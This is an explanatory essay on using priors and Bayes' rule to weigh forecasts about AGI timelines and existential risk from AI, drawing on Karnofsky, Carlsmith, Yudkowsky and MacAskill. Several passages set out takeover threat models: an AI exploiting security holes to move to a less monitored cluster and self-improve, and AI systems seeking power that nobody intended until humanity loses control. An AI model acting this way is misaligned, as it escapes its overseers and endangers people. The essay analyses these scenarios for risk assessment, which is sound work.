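# How to evaluate extraordinary claims about future AI using subjective priors

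## What makes a claim about future AI extraordinary, and what a prior does

A prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before considering a particular body of evidence. Priors matter a great deal in debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), because many claims about it describe unprecedented events, and listeners often reject them before looking at the arguments. Statisticians and philosophers know how a prior should combine with evidence, but they agree much less on which prior to use, and this causes most of the difficulty in evaluating claims about AI.

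The claims vary in boldness. The mildest is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost, will arrive within about ten years. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered something close to AGI. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and had in mind systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. He put the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

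A bolder claim is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of this view, has described how it might happen. An AI system training on an internet-connected computer finds security holes, moves to a less closely monitored computing cluster, and improves itself there until it is smart enough to kill everyone. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, extracted this chain from an interview he gave to the Lex Fridman podcast. The chain has no date, so forecasters add a deadline such as 2100 so that the claim can turn out true or false.

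The boldest claim is that this century will determine the entire later future. Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that ours is the "most important century" in one sense or another, and his conditional estimates show how someone could reach such a figure. If transformative AI comes this century, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he gave at least a 50% chance that whatever took over could create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Combined with a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century, these estimates give a probability of at least one in six, which is high for a claim about the next several billion years.

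### An old rule

The usual reply is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the saying famous in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, while discussing levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, traced versions of it back to 1708, when Benjamin Bayly wrote that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". The sociologist Marcello Truzzi used nearly the same wording as Sagan in 1975.

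David Hume gave the reasoning behind the rule in his 1748 essay on miracles. He argued that when someone reports a marvel, we have to weigh our experience of nature against our experience of witnesses. If someone reports that a piece of lead hung in the air when released, Hume would have us believe it only if a false report would be more miraculous than floating lead. Early in the next century, Pierre-Simon Laplace restated the idea in terms of chance. He called an event extraordinary if it belongs to a class with very few members, such as drawing the only black ball from an urn that also holds 999,999 white ones, and he held that the more extraordinary the event, the stronger the proof it needs.

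David Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complained that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Truzzi defined it as "unexpected", but Deming thought this was just as vague, since what surprises us depends on our own experience. Drawing on Hume, he used a stricter definition: a claim is extraordinary only when a huge number of observations contradict that specific claim. If people have watched lead fall a million times, on his reading it takes a million and one sightings of floating lead to establish the opposite. A claim that is merely new contradicts no observations. Millions of falling stones were no evidence against the aeroplane, because stones have no engines or wings.

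By this standard none of the three AI claims is extraordinary, because there is no record of earlier civilisations building AGI and coming through unharmed. But the standard is too strict to be of much use. Deming holds that earlier trials stop counting if even one condition differs, and no two cases are alike in every respect. Taken literally, this would mean that even Hume's record of falling lead is no evidence about the next piece of lead. Someone has to judge which differences matter, and much of the argument about AI is over that judgement.

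People still use the saying in the loose form that Deming disliked. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He also argued the case on the Lex Fridman podcast, and Koçak and colleagues used a group of language models to reconstruct that argument as a set of stated and unstated premises.

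In their reconstruction, Andreessen says that arguments for existential risk offer no testable hypothesis, and that a claim without one is religious speculation, not science. He also says the arguments contradict themselves, since they involve an AI capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a code bug or blind rule-following makes it go wrong. He invokes the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, with "proof" in place of "evidence", and concludes that the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence is unfounded speculation.

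To apply the saying to AI, Andreessen needs the further premise that "AI will destroy humanity" is an extraordinary claim. Koçak and colleagues mark this premise as implicit, meaning that he relied on it without stating it. The wording is the models', not Andreessen's, although two human reviewers accepted 196 of the 200 reasoning chains in a test sample without reservation. Yudkowsky, whose chain they set beside his, treats the same outcome as the plausible end of a series of steps. Both men could agree that human extinction would be appalling, but they disagree about whether it is improbable. "Extraordinary" can mean either, which makes the two easy to confuse.

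People also use "extraordinary" to mean "startling", but a startling claim can be very probable. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong ordinary evidence is enough* gives the example of Julius Caesar's last breath. The atmosphere has about ten thousand billion billion times the volume of a single breath, and a breath contains roughly that many molecules. So once the air had mixed, every breath anyone took held about one molecule that Caesar exhaled as he died. Textbook knowledge is enough to make this startling conclusion nearly certain. Anyone who uses Sagan's saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence against a claim therefore has to show that the claim is improbable given what we already know.

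### Probability as a degree of confidence

The meaning of "improbable" is unclear for a claim about future AI. Laplace could count the balls in his urn, and an insurer can count past fires, but AGI can arrive for the first time only once, if at all, so there are no past cases to count. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, independently developed a subjective account of probability that covers such cases. They treated a probability as a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident a person is in a claim, whether or not the event can happen again.

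They tied the number to betting. Someone's probability for AGI by 2036 is the price, as a fraction of a dollar, that she considers fair for a ticket that pays one dollar if AGI arrives by then. Her prices have to fit together. If she would pay 60 cents for that ticket, and also 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI does *not* arrive by 2036, she will spend $1.20 to collect exactly $1 whatever happens. People can rule out sure losses of this kind only by keeping their prices within the ordinary rules of probability. (Bets are an awkward measure for human extinction, since nobody would be left to pay out. There the price serves only as a way of picturing how confident one is.)

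On this account, a person's probabilities only have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a 1% chance and no AGI by then a 99% chance is as consistent as someone who says 60% and 40%.

### Bayes' rule

A further rule governs how a person should change her mind. It takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9. For a claim H and evidence E:

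P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor. The posterior is the probability of the claim after considering the evidence. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a claim has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and the evidence is 100 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 100 to 999, which is a probability of 100/1,099, or about 9%. This evidence is strong by most standards, but the claim is still probably false. Someone who started with a prior of 1 in 10 and accepted the same evidence would end at about 92%.

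| Prior | After a Bayes factor of 10 | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |

The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from Bayes' rule if "extraordinary" means a low prior for the claim and a large Bayes factor for the evidence. A claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs a Bayes factor of 999 to reach even odds. Deming was right that such claims don't require a special category of evidence. Ten independent observations, each only twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, have a combined Bayes factor of 1,024.

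The size of the factor depends on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a witness who is wrong one time in a thousand reports that Laplace's black ball came out of the urn. White balls are so much more common that nearly all such reports would be mistakes, and the chance that the ball was black is about 0.1%. Now suppose the balls are numbered from one to a million, and the same witness reports number 417,263. That draw was just as improbable, but we should be about 99.9% sure he is right, because a mistaken witness could have named any of the other numbers and would have no particular reason to choose this one.

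Clever people would quite likely have produced a persuasive argument for AI catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, as they have for many dangers that came to nothing. The mere existence of such an argument therefore has a Bayes factor not far above 1, so any force the argument has must come from its content.

### Where "that's too wild" comes from

If "extraordinary" means "low prior", then calling a claim extraordinary is itself a claim that needs support. Andreessen offered none. Karnofsky, who at first had the sceptical reaction himself, tried to explain what might cause it. He suggested that when people can find no concrete flaw in a view but still feel that it is "just too wild", they usually have in mind some salient way of looking at the matter, often oversimplified but relevant, that makes the view appear very unlikely.

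His examples come from ordinary life. A founder says that her startup will be the next Google, but of perhaps millions of startups, the vast majority end up nothing like Google, including many whose founders were sure they would. Someone predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years, but it has been very far from obsolete for hundreds of years. In each case the salient view supplies a prior and a burden of proof. To meet that burden, the founder has to explain what sets her company apart from all the others that had the same hopes.

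This describes the reaction well but does not show when it is right. For almost any specific prediction, somebody can find a view on which it looks hopeless. Google, for example, was once one of the startups in the count. Karnofsky concluded that with AI the reaction is reasonable at first but ultimately mistaken. He reviewed four salient views (how many centuries there are, how long people have been trying to build AI, how fast economies grow, and how earlier forecasts turned out) and judged that none of them makes his estimates incredible once specific evidence is taken into account. He noted that three of the four reviews relied on reports by his own foundation.

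### Two kinds of reason

A person can apply any of these salient views without knowing how an AI system works. They are examples of meta-level reasoning, or reasoning about the kind of claim being made, our place in history, or the reliability of the people judging the claim. The simplest example is counting centuries. Karnofsky notes that humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, so if our future is about as long as our past, a century chosen at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important one.

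Object-level evidence consists of facts and arguments about AI systems themselves and their effects, such as Yudkowsky's observation that developers train AI on computers with a live internet connection.

The distinction between meta-level and object-level considerations is not the same as the distinction between prior and evidence. News that a respected forecaster has a poor record is meta-level evidence, and a prior can already include plenty of object-level knowledge about computers. People often start with meta-level considerations and then turn to the object level, but Bayes' rule doesn't require that order. It does require that each fact enter the calculation only once.

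People disagree about how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume warned against overly fine arguments and long chains of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. Yudkowsky's chain, from a security hole to the death of everyone, is long, and no one has observed its later links. The best reply is that someone who judged the aeroplane only by the record of heavy objects, and refused to look at its engine and wings, would have been confidently wrong about whether it could fly.

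### Why people with different priors may stay apart

No accepted method fixes the prior for a one-off event. In the urn example, the number of balls fixes it, but AGI has no equivalent, and Ramsey and de Finetti require only that a person's probabilities be consistent. Even a single meta-level view can give very different priors. Counting centuries gave a prior no lower than 1 in 100,000, assuming that the future is as long as the past. Karnofsky points out that the same count gives less than 1 in 10 million if civilisation lasts for billions of years.

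Readers with different priors will come to agree if they see enough evidence and agree on how strongly each piece counts. If one reader starts at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10, one piece of evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 moves them to 9% and 92%, which is further apart than where they began. A second independent piece of the same strength moves them to 91% and 99.9%, and after a third they hardly differ. The exception is a reader who starts at exactly zero, whom no amount of evidence would move.

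Evidence about the arrival of AGI is in steady supply, since new systems appear all the time. Evidence about existential catastrophe is poor, because the decisive observation would come too late to be useful. Agreement on how to interpret the evidence is even harder to get. For example, two people might both start at 1 in 10 that AI will escape human control, then watch ten incidents in which a system misbehaves and its developers repair the fault. The first thinks each incident is twice as likely if control will eventually fail than if it won't, and the second thinks it is half as likely. After ten incidents, the first puts the probability of escape at 99% and the second at about 0.01%.

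Two guests in the podcast debate could fill these roles. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, so he would see a repaired fault as part of that normal process. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require software that stays free of bugs for a century or more, and that we would get no second try after an existential failure. He could fairly take every new fault, repaired or not, as a sign that this standard can't be met.

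Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern in the podcast as a whole. They compared thousands of pairs of opposing conclusions about existential risk and used language models to identify the premises at the root of each disagreement. Claims of current fact made up 38.6% of the premises but 19.0% of the root disagreements. Claims about cause and effect made up 28.6% of the premises and 40.1% of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up 10.7% and 25.7%. The exact shares deserve little weight, because the speakers were all guests on one podcast and language models did the sorting. But the overall pattern is what one would expect if the speakers know most of the same facts and disagree about what those facts make probable.

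Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree more fundamentally. Koçak and colleagues list two root disagreements between them, one of which is whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content. A person who thinks they have none will treat every such argument as having a Bayes factor of 1, which leaves any prior unchanged.

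## Stating the claim precisely enough to give it a probability

Andreessen and Yudkowsky couldn't settle their disagreement by exchanging probabilities that "AI will destroy humanity", because the claim doesn't define a specific event. It has no date, and it leaves open whether a world where people survive under the control of machines would count. An assessment therefore starts by stating what would have to happen, by when, and how we would recognise it.

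The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a good example of a precisely stated claim. The institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts in tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them how likely AGI is before 2100. A system would count as AGI if it was on the market, outperformed a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. AGI counts as existing once more than half of the panel's members agree that it does. Because the definition uses explicit thresholds, someone who disagrees with it can say which one she would change.

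"Transformative AI" is a much looser term. One definition requires AI to affect the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Critics point out that the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840 and roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. The later growth would not have happened without software, so ordinary computers arguably meet this definition already. Another definition requires software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. Economists could check that, but it leaves out one future people worry about, in which growth slows to 1% a year and machines gradually take control anyway.

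Karnofsky granted that he would not give so loose a term to superforecasters, but he thought it pointed at something important and that most readers would get the idea. His critics asked why anyone should then forecast when it will arrive. The looseness does little harm to a person working out her own view, since she can keep one meaning in mind. It matters more when people compare probabilities, because two people can both say "50% by 2060" and mean different events.

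### Karnofsky's three links

Many bold claims about AI are chains of smaller ones, and a chain has a simple rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Karnofsky's estimates imply a probability of at least one in six that this is the "most important century": 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 17%. The three factors are the probabilities of transformative AI by 2100, the end of human leadership in world events, and a successor able to create a lasting galactic civilisation. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier events. A person who finds galactic civilisations absurd might still accept the last 1/2, because it applies only to worlds that AI has already radically changed.

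Writing out the links also shows that the claim is not a prediction of catastrophe, because humans could lose their leading role to digital people (people who exist as software) as well as to misaligned AI. The last link requires only that somebody could build the galactic civilisation, not that anyone does. A reader who thinks the loss of human leadership is enough to make the century the most important can leave out that link, which doubles the probability to a third.

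The date matters even more. If the later links keep the same probabilities, Karnofsky's estimates for earlier arrival lower the product to about 13% for 2060 and to 2.5% or a little more for 2036.

These numbers are from 2021, and forecasts of advanced AI have mostly moved earlier since. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, which asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so nearly all of the change came between 2022 and 2023.

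The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey of 2026 gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected this around 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Medians don't strictly multiply, and AGI is not quite the event Karnofsky had in mind, but these figures are close to his 50% by 2060, and the 80% by 2100 is above his two thirds. The median expert now holds roughly the view that Karnofsky felt he had to defend against the charge that it was wild.

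Forecasters who use narrower milestones have moved in the same direction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group that maintains the AI Futures Model, reports slightly shorter timelines for an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

Little of this affects the rest of Karnofsky's chain. Replacing two thirds with 80% raises the product only from 17% to 20%. Most of the remaining doubt is about what happens after transformative AI arrives.

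### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a longer chain of premises for the narrower claim that by 2070 humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe because AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claim came true.

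He was considering systems that outperform the best humans at skills that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve. They are labeled "strategic systems" in the table, which gives his probability for each premise, assuming the premises above it are true.

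| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
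| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He went no higher than 65% for the trillion-dollar failure partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and alert people. He gave only 40% to the step from there to the loss of all human power. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humans losing control.

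He also separated the factual question of whether machines take power from the value judgement of whether this would be an existential catastrophe, which depends partly on how good a future the machines would create. But he could not define "existential catastrophe" exactly. If it covers any event that sharply lowers the expected value of the future, then learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought would count as one.

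His 5% estimate leaves out some of the danger from AI, such as a catastrophe in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. In the forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader asked him to estimate the total risk from AI. The reader said that estimates of a specific risk depend on how the author defines it, and that a narrow definition can move part of the danger into another category and give people a false sense of security.

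In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI cannot fully explain the increase, because his other numbers would give only about 8% even if strategic systems were certain to arrive by 2070. He must also have become more worried about a later step, or about routes that the list leaves out. He had warned readers not to rely on his earlier figure. His low and high guesses for the premises gave products from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

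### The quarrel over long chains

Yudkowsky rejects this style of estimate, which he calls the multiple stage fallacy. His standard example, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* retells, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's numbers, Trump's chance should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

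Trump's success does not by itself prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. The 25% is stronger evidence of a mistake. If Trump won the early states, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, and Silver should have accounted for that in his probabilities for the later stages.

For a simpler example, suppose that all the sweets in a jar are the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that the first sweet is blue is one third, and so is the chance that the first hundred are all blue. Multiplying one third by itself a hundred times gives practically zero, because it wrongly treats the colours of the sweets as independent.

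Carlsmith's premises also depend on each other, because the difficulty of controlling strategic systems affects several of them at once. Carlsmith knew this and made his probabilities conditional. Yudkowsky argues that even careful people adjust their estimates too little when they condition on events they have only imagined. He adds that people avoid extreme numbers, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 80% each give about 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%. Lists also tend to leave out other routes to the same end. Trump won so many delegates before the party convention that the fight Silver had listed as the last stage never took place. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method.

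Splitting a claim into steps is still valid, because the multiplication rule holds for any events. The mistakes come from the probabilities assigned and the steps listed. Carlsmith replied that people who skip the steps still depend on them. Several conditions that all have to hold can lie behind a single figure for "AI takes over", and the person giving it may never have thought about some of them. A forecaster in the forum discussion added that good geopolitical forecasters often split up a question, because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. But that forecaster's longest chain had four steps, and geopolitical forecasters soon learn whether they were right.

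Carlsmith also tried to check for the bias by cutting his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this is weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had made the two versions agree. He doubted that the routes his argument left out made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he was right, including them would at most double his estimate.

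The critics' deeper complaint is about which outcome needs explaining. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that Carlsmith asks how we might fail to avoid a catastrophe rather than how we might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching safety also takes several steps, and multiplying their probabilities would make safety look improbable. Another critic told Carlsmith that his 5% estimate meant 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen, which the critic found far too confident. Carlsmith took the worry seriously but did not think it had much force by itself, since he was equally open to 5% being too high.

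*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which is just as easy to make. Listing separate routes to an event can inflate its probability. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. If each has a 10% chance, which may also sound modest, the total is about 65%. The probabilities from a chain towards the catastrophe and a chain towards safety should add up to 100%. When they don't, the gap roughly measures how much the choice of list has shaped the answer.

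### Averaging over possible worlds

Alex Bates kept the chain but replaced its single numbers with ranges. He was competing for a prize that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. He collected estimates for each step from people who follow the subject, mostly in the effective altruism and rationalist communities, and combined them into many synthetic forecasts. The risk of catastrophically losing control of AI was below 1% in about a third of these forecasts and above 35% in 7.6% of them. His headline estimate of the risk was 1.6%.

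He reached it by taking the geometric mean of the odds. He multiplied the odds from all n forecasts together, took the nth root, and converted the result back into a probability. The ordinary average of the same forecasts was 9.65%, close to what the fund already believed.

His critics objected that the geometric mean gives the wrong answer for a bet. Suppose you are equally likely to be in a world where you have a 1% chance of winning and one where you have a 49% chance. You can press a button that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Over many such cases you would win a quarter of the time and gain $5 per press on average, so you should press it. But the geometric mean of the odds gives about a 9% chance of winning, so you would expect to lose money and refuse.

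Bates replied that any single number is only a snapshot and that the spread was what mattered, with most of the danger in a minority of possible worlds. That is useful to know if we can find out which kind of world we are in. But the fund had asked for a probability it could bet on, and the ordinary average is the correct way to get one if the forecasts represent worlds we might be in. The geometric mean is easier to defend as a way to pool different people's opinions, so Bates had some excuse for using it, because his data came from a survey.

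### How much the wording matters

Even in a careful chain, the numbers come from people's answers, which can change a great deal with the question. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*, whether or not anyone used the machines. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

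Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made full automation feel more distant. The answer format also mattered. The forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task was 17 years away when respondents had to name the year, and 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and the published estimate of 2047 gives them equal weight.

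The format of a question can greatly change the answer when probabilities are small. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. One of the institute's researchers has argued that this shows a special difficulty in measuring very low probabilities, and that other survey questions need not be so sensitive to format. That is fair, but many of the commonly quoted estimates of AI catastrophe are percentage answers to this type of question.

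In 2025, the institute's panel, LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel), drew criticism for the wording of its first survey, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that even the slow scenario was bold. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced human eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Bouchard thought offering this as the minimum would pull people's answers upwards. The institute replied that it had asked which scenario would best match reality, so a world with less progress would still count as slow, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

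A subtler problem was that the institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, when the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. The blogger titotal pointed this out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, using the example of an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and a 20% chance that it would wrongly do so if progress were slower. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. Forecasting the panel's vote share involves similar corrections. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

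The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress was, while a vote gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. It noted that its main findings also rested on other evidence. titotal accepted that some questions need a definite result, and proposed asking experts directly how likely they think rapid progress is, then separately how they expect the panel to vote.

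## How unlikely is it that we live at the decisive time?

One objection to the claim that this century will determine the entire future requires no knowledge of AI. If history turns out to be very long, hardly anyone lives at its decisive moment, so a person who thinks she does is probably wrong. Karnofsky's count of centuries is a rough version of this objection. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill developed a more careful one, and the debate about it is a good test of how much meta-level reasoning can settle by itself.

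The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave the debate its name when he wrote in 2011 that we live "during the hinge of history". He expected the coming centuries to be the most dangerous our species will ever face, and thought that wise choices could bring us through them and let our descendants settle the galaxy. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) notes that Parfit's books assert that we live at the hinge without arguing for it, and describes two views that would support the claim. On the "time of perils" view, a phrase of Carl Sagan's, nuclear weapons and soon engineered diseases give us the power to destroy ourselves, but the danger will pass once we grow wiser or settle other planets. On the "value lock-in" view, which MacAskill associates with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, somebody will soon invent a technology, probably AI more capable than humans,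 that lets whoever is in charge at the time fix civilisation's values permanently.

### MacAskill's base rate

MacAskill asked whether people who care about the far future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so the case for spending it today depends on today's opportunities being exceptionally good. He therefore measured a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given sum directly at that time. His version of the hinge of history hypothesis is that we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggested reading this as "among the million most influential".

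He took his prior from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which a person reasons, before she looks at any evidence, as if she were a random draw from everyone in the relevant group. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so the prior probability that a particular Scot is among its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million.

For the hinge of history, the group is everyone still to come. Earth will stay habitable for something like a billion years, or ten million centuries, so even with only a billion people per century there would be 10,000 trillion people. If our descendants also settled one in a thousand of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each, the total would be about a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people is then a million divided by a trillion trillion, or 1 in a million trillion. MacAskill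 compared this with dealing three royal flushes in a row.

MacAskill did not insist on an exact prior. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million, about the chance of winning a lottery. By Bayes' rule, raising that to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. Raising a prior of 1 in a million trillion to 10% takes a factor of about 100 million billion. MacAskill thought informal arguments about future technology were far too weak for either, since he saw little reason to give them much more weight than one good clinical trial.

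MacAskill's hypothesis is hard to establish partly because it is about individuals. Even if the million most influential people in history were all alive today, a random one of the world's 7.7 billion people (the figure this literature uses) would have only a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among them. A reader can therefore reject the hypothesis about herself and still believe that she lives in the decisive century.

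### Why the conclusion looks fishy

A low prior doesn't settle the matter, because evidence overcomes tiny priors all the time. Suppose someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals it face up. Whatever order appears had a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone who sees the cards should believe they are in that order. The witness who reported ball number 417,263 from Laplace's urn should be believed for the same reason.

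Now suppose that the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs up to the ace, then through the other suits. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce this order as any other, but most people would conclude that nobody had shuffled the pack. Suppose they had given this a one in a million chance beforehand. An unshuffled pack might well come out in perfect order, whereas a shuffled one would do so about once in 10^68 deals. After seeing the cards, they should therefore think it around 10^62 times more likely that the pack was not shuffled than that it was.

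MacAskill calls an outcome "fishy" when it is improbable and another explanation, not itself wildly improbable, would make it likely. He thinks the impression of living at the hinge of history is fishy, and that the other explanation is faulty reasoning. Suppose the prior is 1 in 100 million, and only one in 10,000 people living at an ordinary time mistakenly believes she lives at the hinge. Mistaken believers would still outnumber correct ones by about 10,000 to 1.

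There are good reasons to expect mistakes in judging whether our own time is decisive. Events around us are vivid, whereas we take past upheavals for granted and can't picture future ones. MacAskill's example is Li Si, a statesman of ancient China, who urged his ruler to crush the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was right that the opportunity was a big one, since his ruler did go on to unify China. Any mistake he made was in calling it the only such moment. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously, including MacAskill, also have a motive to overstate the danger. And nobody has a good record of telling which events of their own time will matter in the long run.

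However, faulty reasoning is the more likely explanation only if the prior is lower than the rate at which people make this mistake. If the prior were 1 in 1,000 and the rate of mistakes stayed at 1 in 10,000, correct believers would outnumber mistaken ones by about 10 to 1. Critics have therefore mostly disputed the prior.

### The average of 1/N

MacAskill's colleague Andreas Mogensen thought the calculation addressed the wrong question. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) pointed out that MacAskill's hypothesis assumes a vast civilisation will follow us. If we knew the hypothesis was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive for a very long time, and preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit meant almost the reverse, that our time is the hinge because our survival is in doubt.

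Mogensen repaired the argument by claiming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. Someone who thinks extinction within decades is highly probable can accept this, because even a small chance of a trillion trillion people makes the expected number enormous.

The repair changes the mathematics. Let N be the number of people alive now or later, counted in millions. If N equals n, the self-sampling assumption gives a probability of 1/n of being in the top million. Nobody knows N, so a person has to average over its possible values:

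P(in the top million) = sum over n of [P(N = n) × 1/n] = E(1/N)

When the total population N is uncertain, the probability of living at the decisive time is the average of 1/N, which can be much larger than one divided by the expected population, 1/E(N). Suppose that N is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000,000. The average of 1/N is slightly more than one half, because in half of the cases the probability is 1. The expected population is about 500,000, so 1/E(N) is only about 1 in 500,000. The results differ because the average of 1/N depends mostly on the small values of N, while E(N) depends mostly on the large ones.

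Mogensen then supposed a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, however many people there might be otherwise. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's 1 in a million trillion.

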